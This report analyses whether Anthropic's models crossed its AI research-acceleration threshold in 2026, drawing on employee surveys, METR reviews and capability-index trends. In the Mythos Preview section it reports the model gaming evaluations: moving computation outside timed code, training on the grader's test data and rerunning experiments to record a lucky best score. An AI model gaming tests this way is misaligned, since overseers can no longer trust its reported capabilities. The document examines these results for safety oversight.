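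| Mythos Preview | 18 | 1 already; 4 saw a 50% chance within three months | About 4× (geometric mean) |

The surveys are hard to compare because Anthropic kept changing them. For Opus 4.5, it recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding tool, Claude Code, and participants spent over two hours evaluating the model. For Opus 4.6, it deliberately included people from general research channels and from infrastructure and maintenance. Heavy users know the model best, but they may have the jobs that are easiest to automate.

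Anthropic also changed the question. It had asked the first two groups whether the model could completely automate a junior researcher. It asked the Opus 4.6 group whether there was a more than 50% chance that better scaffolding and tools could make the model a "drop-in replacement" within three months, which meant forecasting the effect of software nobody had written yet.

Eleven of the 16 thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their answers looked inconsistent. For instance, one or more thought the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic concluded that each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as zero out of 16.

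This survey was the main basis for the ruling on Opus 4.6. Anthropic also looked at how employees used the model and found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed but that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. Staff complained that the model lacked taste, lost track of large codebases and was bad at revising a plan when it learned something new. But some had seen it finish week-long tasks in less than a day with some guidance. Anthropic called its case "more tenuous than for any previous model" and thought it highly probable that models could cross the threshold in the near future.

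The ruling had limited practical effect. A model that crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold would have required a level of security that Anthropic already applied and a written case that the model's misalignment risks were acceptable. In November 2025, Anthropic had promised to write such a case for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 in a separate sabotage report. This was sensible because the company no longer had to make a close call before acting. But it also gave Anthropic less reason to settle whether a model had crossed the threshold, which is less helpful for anyone scoring forecasts.

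### METR's review of the "very low" risk

Anthropic's first risk report, in February 2026, put the risk of a catastrophe from automated research at "very low". Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Opus 4.6 cannot yet do the job of an entry-level researcher.
2. It is therefore not close to automating all the work of AI research.
3. AI research serves as an early proxy for other fields, such as energy or weapons.
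4. So no dangerous field is close to full automation, and the risk is very low for now.

Anthropic supported the first step mainly with the survey of 16. It also tracked how fast its models were improving and found "relatively steady" exponential progress over the past year or so, but had low confidence in that estimate.

METR spent about two months checking this argument, with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. It accepted the conclusion in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), but found that the published evidence was not enough to establish it. If METR had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic.

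The most damaging objection to the survey is that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had privately put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold. A survey like that can show that employees don't expect a model to cross the threshold, but not that the risk is very low.

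METR also objected to the survey's framing. The survey's title mentioned "ASL 4", Anthropic's name for a stricter tier of safeguards, and employees read in the introduction that their answers would be a main input on whether Anthropic could rule out ASL 4. The key table covered capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Employees who wanted to be helpful, or who would rather not trigger new safeguards, could easily tell which answer was expected.

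Anthropic also followed up only with the five people whose answers implied more risk, so someone who had misread the question and answered "unlikely" would not have had the same chance to correct their answer. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

One of the five never changed their answer. Anthropic had decided that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the missing reply as a no. The accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer directly. In METR's summary of May 8, 2026, this is the only significant complaint about how Anthropic presented its evidence, and the others are about how much the evidence could prove.

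METR also raised two objections that weren't about the survey. The third step assumes that AI research is an early warning for other fields. METR thought this was probably true, but it wanted an argument for it and found none. It also pointed out that progress could speed up dangerously without full automation, for instance if people still chose the direction of research and AI systems did the rest. METR therefore rated itself "uncertain" on whether ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low.

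This last objection seems right, and Anthropic's own policy supports it. By February, the policy's threshold was compressing two years of progress into one. That does not require replacing everybody, so a survey about replacing a junior employee hardly addresses whether a model has reached the threshold.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, mostly because of evidence outside the report. It had its own evaluations, and people had been using Opus 4.6 for months with no credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared usage analysis, benchmark results and examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found meaningful but not sufficient. The public record of safe use did not exist when Anthropic made its ruling in February, so the later evidence supports the ruling but does not show that Anthropic had good enough grounds for it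 at the time.

METR sent Anthropic two versions of the review, one on the report as it stood and one on the report with the revisions METR expected. Anthropic was expected to make two small changes, disclosing the missing answer and adding the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements that employees had been asked to imagine. These changes would make the account of the survey accurate but would not fix the coarse answers, the leading wording or the gap in the argument about acceleration.

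For later surveys, METR recommended more participants, neutral wording and an answer option such as "very unlikely (<1%)". It also suggested reporting earlier signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on different research inputs.

A weakness of the review was that its terms let Anthropic veto publication. METR wants future terms to allow only redactions. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing, even though the review was unflattering.

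### Why people misjudge their own speed

METR was skeptical of the survey partly because of its own early-2025 experiment, in which open-source developers took 19% longer with AI. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%.

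The developers couldn't know how long a task they finished with AI would have taken without it. Random assignment makes it possible to estimate the difference on average, which a survey can't do. Waiting for a model to produce code may also feel easier than writing it, and people can mistake less effort for less time.

The developers thought they had cut their time by 20%, which means working 1.25 times as fast, but they took 19% longer, which means working 0.84 times as fast. They therefore overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff were wrong by the same factor, the median of 2× for Opus 4.6 would really be about 1.3×, which removes most of the gain, and the 4× for Mythos Preview would be about 2.7×, which is still a large gain. The factor may not carry over to other people and much better tools.

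METR's February 2026 follow-up indicates that the original slowdown is a poor guide to current tools. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some stayed out of the study, and others held back the tasks where they expected AI to help most. METR decided it had to redesign the experiment.

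Developers are probably no longer slower when they use AI, but the finding that they misjudged their speed still holds. That finding has become harder to check, because a good trial needs people who are willing to work without AI.

An exaggerated speedup makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so it doesn't weaken a "not crossed" ruling. But employees' answers to the replacement question could be wrong in either direction, because they had to guess what a new model could do with tools that did not exist yet. METR was especially doubtful that people could judge this for a model they had not used much.

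### Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic had to rule on Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. The model set new highs on the open-ended tests and passed the 40-hour level on two of the three tasks that have one. It also cheated in new ways. In the language model training task it moved the computation outside the timed part of the program, and in the forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded the runs its checks flagged and had people confirm the top scores.

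*Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, inferred from the two 40-hour results that the model's 50% time horizon probably exceeded 40 hours. The inference is weak because the kernel score is the best of several runs and both tasks have a clear numerical score to optimize. METR estimated only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

An unnamed outside tester ran a more realistic trial, giving an early version of Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution depended on five key insights. Mythos Preview rediscovered four, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The tester estimated that an experienced research engineer would need several days to a week to find, test and implement those four. Mythos Preview missed the fifth partly because it lacked time and partly because it was overconfident and tested its hypotheses too little. The task was unusually easy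 to check.

Anthropic introduced its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, to see whether overall progress had sped up. The method fits a capability score for each of about 300 models and a difficulty score for each of hundreds of benchmarks, all on one scale. Anthropic then plots the scores of its best models over time, fits one straight line before a chosen breakpoint and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one.

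The ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of three recent models served as the breakpoint. Most of that range is above two, the rate named in Anthropic's threshold. The estimate is uncertain because few benchmarks are hard enough to measure a model this strong precisely, and with the latest breakpoint the second line depends on little more than Mythos Preview. Anthropic still accepted that its progress had accelerated, so its ruling depended on the cause.

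Anthropic gave four reasons for not crediting AI with the gains. Its most direct evidence was that the researchers responsible for the gains it could identify said in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the models of the time. Anthropic kept the details secret for commercial reasons but shared more of them with outside reviewers. The researchers' account may well be true, but it is another self-report, and they might remember their own ideas better than a model's contribution to them.

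Anthropic also noted that the trend up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, whereas the ruling concerns what Mythos Preview itself will do. This is correct but doesn't strengthen the ruling. The trend also could not show that Mythos Preview was below the threshold, because nobody had yet seen the models it would help to build.

The third reason is that progress does not rise in proportion to researchers' productivity. Despite the 4× productivity figure from the staff survey, Anthropic estimated that the overall multiplier on progress was below 2×, and that reaching 2× through productivity gains would take roughly ten times the observed uplift.

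Those two numbers allow a rough check. Suppose the rate of progress is multiplied by u^e, where u is the uplift in researchers' output and e is the elasticity. If it takes an uplift of 40 to double progress, then 40^e = 2 and e is about 0.19. An uplift of 4 then gives 4^0.19, or about 1.3 times the normal rate. But with an elasticity of 0.5, the same uplift would double progress, and the model would arguably meet the threshold. The result depends far more on the elasticity than on the precision of the survey, and Anthropic published neither its estimate of the elasticity nor the method behind it.

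*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, says that the survey figure, if real, would call for radically shorter forecasts. It also complains that virtually no information about the survey was public, not even the exact question. The figure was about the only direct public evidence of acceleration at the time, and it concerned a model that outsiders could not try. The criticism is fair, since Anthropic had published more about its survey on Opus 4.6, where the answers were less alarming.

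Anthropic applied a stricter rule to its earlier surveys for Opus 4 and Opus 4.5. It would rule out that a model had crossed the threshold only if fewer than half the participants thought the model could replace a junior researcher and the median productivity gain was below 3×. Mythos Preview would easily have met the first condition but probably not the second, since a geometric mean of about 4× suggests a median above 3×. Anthropic had set no such rule for Opus 4.6, and by April that threshold no longer existed.

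Finally, Anthropic had investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution by itself. Each contribution was real, but smaller than or different from what people had first thought. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a person's idea. Anthropic acknowledged a selection bias, since it had followed up only the positive claims.

Another possible cause is size, since a model much larger than the Opus line could score above the trend without any speedup in research. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4.7, which it released soon after Mythos Preview, about one AECI point above the old trend, within the margin of error. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above. The old trend rose by 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was about five months ahead of it and Opus 4.7 less than one month. A general acceleration should have lifted both models. A one-time jump in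 size would explain the difference, but so would a research advance that Anthropic used only in Mythos Preview. It was also too early for Mythos Preview to have contributed much to its successors.

The ruling rested mainly on the judgment of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer rather than on these arguments. From talking to employees and watching research at the company, the officer judged that Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and engineers, especially the senior ones. To give outsiders some sense of this, Anthropic published three examples of the model's failures. In one, a user found four errors in a tutorial the model had written, and kept finding them after twice asking it to check the facts. In another, it gave two confident but contradictory answers to a question that a single test could settle. In the third, it reran the same code in about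 160 further experiments to get a lucky measurement it could record as a new best.

These are serious faults in a researcher, and several people at Anthropic had been working on such problems for months. But three chosen examples can't show how often the model fails, and a company could find embarrassing mistakes by human employees too. Anthropic conceded that the basis for its judgment was hard to explain to others. It ruled that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but "with less confidence than for any prior model".

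The ruling on Mythos Preview leaves open whether the model had reached AI R&D-4, the level Anthropic expected its models to cross soon. One of the 18 employees thought it had. Anthropic suspected that the number would fall if it discussed the answers with them, as it had in February, but it did not do so this time. Anthropic had ruled that Opus 4.6, released two months earlier and less capable, had not reached AI R&D-4. Its rulings therefore don't settle whether a 2025 forecast that a Claude model would reach that level by mid-2026 was correct.

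## Had Anthropic's models crossed its acceleration threshold by autumn 2026?

In April 2026 Anthropic accepted that its models were improving faster than before but concluded that AI was not the reason. By November, METR's findings had made that position much harder to defend. After eleven weeks of work at the company, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration. This is close to Anthropic's threshold, which is a doubled rate of progress with automated research as a plausible cause. In early November Anthropic had still not declared that its models had crossed the threshold, though it told prospective investors that the models might soon cross it.

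### From code output to a stock-market filing

In mid-2026 the Anthropic Institute, the company's research arm, published a report on AI systems that help to build their successors. Tom's Hardware reported in *Anthropic warns Claude AI is building itself faster than expected* that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase. The institute warned that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs and builds its successor with little human input. It wanted the world to keep the option of slowing or pausing frontier development.

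A share of code is a poor measure of speed, but Anthropic also published a figure for output. In the second quarter of 2026, its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated how much this could raise a researcher's total output, of which code is only a part. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every model Kwa tried gave a gain of more than 2× from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

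A simple model shows how such a number arises. Suppose output is proportional to code^s × other work^(1−s), where s is the share of time that coding used to take. If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2.8 if coding took half the time and 2 if it took a third. This formula lets researchers substitute code for other work. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that if every project instead needed code and thinking in fixed proportions, and coding took half the time, code output could at most double. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that Anthropic's staff use far more code per project than before. According to another comment, when code is easier to produce, a product team can test more ideas but finds good ones about as often as before. Some of Anthropic's extra code is probably less valuable for this reason.

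Anthropic published its next risk report on August 14, covering its models as of July 15. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said that Claude produced a "large majority" of its merged code and that AI was speeding up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic used the strongest model in the report, "Model 2", heavily inside the company and had no plans to release it. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that Anthropic said it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in the models.

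The size of Model 2's lead also depends on the measure. On a test of how well a model can substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. On the AECI, Anthropic's general capability index, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, guesses that the index understates Model 2 because Anthropic did not give it the general skills of a public release. If so, an index made from hundreds of benchmarks can understate gains in research ability, which is what the threshold is about.

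METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and that the company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

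METR is right about this, because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but it made an estimate very close to the threshold look clearly below it.

Anthropic's policy can require outside review only once a model passes the threshold, so with the estimate just under 2, a review was optional. Anthropic's trust could have asked for one but had not, according to Mowshowitz. But Anthropic had already invited outside scrutiny from METR, whose staff started work two days before the report came out.

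Anthropic assessed its models against the threshold again in late September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz gives the card's estimate of the speedup as at least 1.5×, which does not rule out 2×.

About six weeks later, Anthropic wrote in the registration statement for its stock-market debut that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) says the offering could be the largest ever, and *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) drew attention to the phrase. The statement isn't a ruling on whether the threshold was met, and such documents tend to err toward alarm because companies that sell shares have a legal motive to list every risk they can foresee. But it would be odd for a company to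 warn investors about a crossing it considered remote.

### What METR saw and what it could publish

On November 5, METR published an assessment of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research and a review of the corresponding section of the August risk report. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI.

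This was far more than METR had for its ten-day test of Opus 5.5. It saw measurements from both pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, the other main stage of training. It also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup and its forecasts for a future model. As Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

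One member of the METR team had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. Partway through METR's work, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review of the February risk report, but it redacted nothing. This time METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. Of these, Bot Mutiny lists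 key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic's reason is respectable. If the danger is that AI research speeds up too much, publishing methods that speed it up would add to the danger. The argument is stronger for methods than for summary figures, such as how fast algorithms are improving, though a rival might learn something from those too.

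Outsiders can examine the rate of improvement, at least roughly, because METR published its AECI chart, but the redactions prevent them from examining METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were significantly uncertain, so full disclosure might not have settled the matter. Mowshowitz wants Congress to obtain the full report. METR noted that it could lose future access to companies by criticizing redactions, which is a reason to take its complaint seriously.

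### How fast the models were improving

METR measured acceleration by comparing the slope of Anthropic's AECI scores before and after October 2025. The later slope is 1.9 times as steep, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the past year's improvement would have taken about two years.

The new estimate is near the bottom of the range Anthropic gave in April (1.86 to 4.3) but draws on more models, including some unreleased ones. According to Mowshowitz, the ratio was about 1.7 in the system card for a recent Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and rose to about 1.9 when METR included the latest internal models.

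METR's estimate is less certain than the interval suggests, because the interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests that this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that scores on the two indexes are not directly comparable because most of Anthropic's benchmarks are internal and only sparsely linked to public ones.

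METR's overall judgment was that the rate was about two, though it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. This judgment covers only well-specified tasks, on benchmarks that models are increasingly saturating.

Two straight lines may also be the wrong shape for the trend. Mythos Preview was much stronger than the models before it, and a single jump can make a later trend look steeper than it is. Earlier in 2026, Todd suggested in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the model might be a one-off, caused by an unusually large increase in training compute. Based on the public models alone, one can still argue that capability jumped once, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace.

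dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, tested this by having Claude Opus 5.5 redraw METR's chart with different trend lines. A jump with no change in slope did not fit. A jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model, so dprkay also tried a version in which the slope changes ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview, and got 1.69.

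| Analysis | Later pace relative to earlier pace |
|---|---|
| METR, main estimate | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, all developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgment | About 2; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| dprkay, one jump and a new slope | 1.63 |
| dprkay, the same with a ten-week delay | 1.69 |

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This counts against the larger-model explanation, although dprkay notes that METR may have meant only the change in slope, which would not rule out a jump from a larger model. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, adds some support for METR's view in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that algorithmic progress had dominated recent gains and that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations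 to train. Anthropic could still have trained one unusually large model.

The choice between these shapes matters because 1.63 is clearly below Anthropic's threshold of 2, while 1.9 is barely below it. dprkay's best guess combines the shapes, with a pace of about 1.5 for much of 2026 and, more recently, about 2.

A later figure suggests that the fast pace continued. Lifland (2026) noted in *Seth Lifland's Shortform* that Kaplan's post mentions an internal model with an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Claude Fable 5.2, the best public model. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the index now rises about 29 points a year, so the 6.9-point gap represents almost three months of progress. At the pace before October 2025, the same gain would have taken about five and a half months. A commenter replying to Lifland calculated that the internal model was on the recent trend.

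### What a doubling requires of researchers

If AI has doubled the overall rate of progress, it must have made the researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates that it made them about ten times as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

1. **From overall progress to algorithms.** Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms. Cotra assumes that AI speeds up only the algorithms and that training compute grows as before. Algorithms must then make up for the part that hasn't sped up. If a is the normal growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and c that of compute, both on a logarithmic scale, the new algorithmic rate must be 2(a + c) − c, which is 2 + c/a times the old one. That is 3 if the two contribute equally and 2.5 if algorithms contribute twice as much as compute. Cotra widens the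 range to 2–3 because both the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.
2. **From algorithms to labor.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experiment compute matter equally, in what economists call a Cobb-Douglas model, so the rate of discovery is proportional to √(labor × experiment compute). If experiment compute has not sped up, effective labor must rise by the square of 2–3, or 4–9 times.
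3. **From the start of the acceleration to today.** Each new improvement takes more work to find than the last. Growth in staff and computing power used to offset this, but faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, while hiring continues at about the old rate. The help from AI must therefore keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of acceleration, Cotra guesses that it must be about tenfold.

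Anthropic's example illustrates the first step. In it, a year at double the rate means 81-fold growth. If computing power still only triples, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient instead of three times, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

Cotra compares the tenfold figure to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside, doing everything, including reading and thinking, ten times as fast. That would usually be a larger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12× from the company's internal models, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the tenfold figure.

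The second step is the most sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithms must advance 2.5 times as fast, and labor and experiment compute are equally important, labor must rise 6.3-fold. If labor's weight is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the requirement falls to 4.6-fold, and if it is 0.3, it rises to 21-fold. Nobody has published a reliable value of this weight for a frontier laboratory. The first step is also uncertain. If algorithmic progress has dominated, as Kaplan wrote, c/a is small and algorithms need to advance only about twice as fast, which would require about a 4-fold rise in labor at equal weights.

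Anthropic's April estimate implied that doubling the normal rate takes a much larger uplift, about 40×. On that basis, the 12× that staff now report gives 1.6 times the normal rate, which is below Anthropic's threshold. If 10× is enough for a doubling, 12× gives 2.1 times the normal rate, which is above it. Staff may also be overestimating the uplift, since developers in METR's early-2025 trial overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

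The code figures suggest a smaller gain. The simple calculation, with half the time spent on coding, gives an uplift of 2.8×, which makes algorithmic progress about 1.7 times as fast in Cotra's model. If compute and algorithms normally contribute equally, overall progress is about 1.3 times as fast. That figure covers only coding agents in the spring, before Anthropic had its latest models, so it does not refute a doubling by October. It does show how much extra help researchers would need from AI outside coding.

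The derivation also can't show that AI caused the doubling, because it assumes this. Anyone who finds a tenfold speedup unbelievable can reject that assumption and conclude that something else caused part of the acceleration.

There is some reason for doubt. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI working entirely alone could not yet make major advances in the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In 2025, METR had also set a tenfold speedup as its level of concern, and thought that reaching it would require nearly full automation of engineering. If Cotra's figure is right, Anthropic had roughly reached that level within a year. METR has not publicly concluded that it did.

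Cotra also argues that the acceleration could compound, because faster research produces better models, which speed up research again, and that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the details on bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked for them or what it found.

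### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and called this judgment substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025, so its claim about AI is mainly about why the fast pace has lasted.

The best public objection is in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The Epoch index for the whole industry also became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived. That acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed nothing like it at the time. Anthropic's acceleration came in late 2025, was about as large, and is visible in the public index even without internal models. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 acceleration, because agents were not good enough yet. So perhaps Anthropic got the gains from large-scale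 reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

This explanation accounts for the similar size of the two breaks. It might also explain why METR's ratio falls to 1.4 when it includes all developers' models, since OpenAI's earlier acceleration would have raised the industry's pace before October 2025. OpenAI's steeper trend continued for a long time without much help from agents, so a lasting acceleration at Anthropic does not by itself suggest that AI was the cause.

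METR's statement about training compute is also consistent with this explanation, because a company can move computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning while its total grows at the usual rate. METR saw how Anthropic divided its training compute, so it may have had good grounds for rejecting the explanation, but the public can't tell.

A late start for reinforcement learning and growing help from AI could both explain the acceleration, and METR's account allows for both. Reinforcement learning could have started it, and help from AI could have sustained it as the gains from reinforcement learning ran out. dprkay thinks reinforcement learning's share of compute is now very high and may be impossible to double again. If so, that source of growth should fade, and a trend that stays steep or steepens further through 2027 would favor METR's explanation.

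Hiring is another possible explanation. By dprkay's count, two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, one as the biggest factor and the other as one of the two biggest. Anthropic redacted a third researcher's favored explanation, leaving only the words "non-AI factor". So at least some of these researchers did not put AI first, though a handful of quotations can't show what most of Anthropic's researchers think.

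*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) draws on data that OpenAI published in November about its own research. OpenAI researchers' use of coding tools and tokens had risen by about 900% since July, and a naive reading of code per contributor suggested an eightfold gain in productivity. But the number of experiments per researcher had almost leveled out. Grendel1209 argues that OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's, so if AI help were doubling progress at Anthropic, something similar should be visible at OpenAI, unless the two companies use AI very differently.

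Cotra's model already assumes that experiment compute is scarce, so a flat number of experiments is only limited evidence against it. Labor can still add value if researchers choose better experiments and learn more from each one. But most of the gain would then have to come from research judgment, and outside tests in 2026 found models much weaker at that than at engineering. METR's 80% is plausible on the public evidence but far from established, and a share of 50% is equally defensible.

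### Applying Anthropic's wording

METR addressed the August ruling in its second document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models "had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The main issue was now acceleration short of full automation, which METR had raised in May as a gap in Anthropic's argument.

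Cotra went further, concluding from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Whether that is right depends on the threshold's wording since July 8, which includes several conditions.

To cross the threshold, progress must be twice the fastest rate Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without much help from AI. METR's central estimate of the ratio is 1.9, just short of that, and its interval extends well above and below. METR also acknowledged that the historical rate might have been unusually slow, in which case the true ratio is lower. But the threshold counts progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed.

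Progress must also be twice the rate Anthropic "would otherwise expect", and the main difficulty is that this phrase can be read in two ways. If it means the rate expected from the earlier trend, the ratio is again about 1.9. If it means the rate without AI, the ratio is lower. For example, if the old rate was 1, the current rate is 1.9, and AI caused 80% of the increase, then the rate without AI would be 1.18, and the current rate is about 1.6 times that. With the same share for AI, the current rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate before AI had doubled progress in this sense. This may partly explain why Anthropic could report less than a doubling in August and September while METR arrived at about two.

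The condition on causes is easier to meet because it requires only that automated research *plausibly* accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. A rival explanation such as nostalgebraist's would rule this out only if it made a substantial contribution from AI implausible. The last condition is that the trend seems likely to lead to still greater acceleration. METR found no obvious bottlenecks, which is consistent with this condition, but the evidence for it is mostly redacted.

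Under the policy, a model would also cross the threshold if it could replace the whole research and engineering staff at competitive cost. Anthropic found Opus 5.5 far from that, which is not seriously disputed and is consistent with METR's finding about autonomous contributions.

So Cotra's conclusion is a reasonable reading of the threshold. By October the acceleration was close enough to 2 that either ruling would have been defensible, though a confident "not crossed" would have been hard to justify. The case for a crossing is weaker for July, because less of the acceleration had happened by then and, on dprkay's reading, the pace for much of the year was nearer 1.5.

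Anthropic tightened the threshold's definition one week before the date that the August report covers, which complicates any verdict. The report includes a section on the change. Mowshowitz found the new wording harder to parse but acceptable. He expects that Anthropic would act on an obviously risky model even if it stayed below a threshold, and that if a model technically crossed one in a way that seemed harmless, Anthropic would change the threshold or otherwise ignore the crossing. That may be a sensible way to manage risk, but it makes the absence of a declared crossing weak evidence that progress has not doubled.

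## How did OpenAI and Google DeepMind rule on their models?

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI ruled that GPT-6.2 Astra meets its High threshold for AI self-improvement, the lower of OpenAI's two levels. Google DeepMind ruled that Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Gemini 3 models it assessed up to February 2026, had reached none of its levels for machine-learning R&D. Anthropic came close to declaring in August and September 2026 that its models had crossed its AI research threshold, but did not do so.

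| Date | Model | Ruling on AI research | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No level reached | RE-Bench, below the alert mark |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High | Coding and research tests |
| Nov 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | Coding and research tests |
| Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | No level reached | RE-Bench, below the alert mark |
| Feb 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No level reached | RE-Bench, below the alert mark |
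| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Below High | New suite of research tasks |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Below High | The same suite; 78% on research debugging |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | High | Tests OpenAI designated for the High level |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Sol | Below High | Tests OpenAI designated for the High level |

None of these rulings covers replication, since both companies had already dropped their levels for it.

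### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

OpenAI ruled GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below its High threshold after testing them on research work. The models had to reproduce the results of published machine-learning papers from scratch, compete in data-science contests, and recreate pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) written by OpenAI staff. The hardest test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A (OPQA), consisted of problems that had each delayed an OpenAI project by at least a day. Both models managed roughly half of the pull requests but less than a tenth of OPQA. They seemed to be useful programmers who could seldom work out why a difficult experiment had gone wrong.

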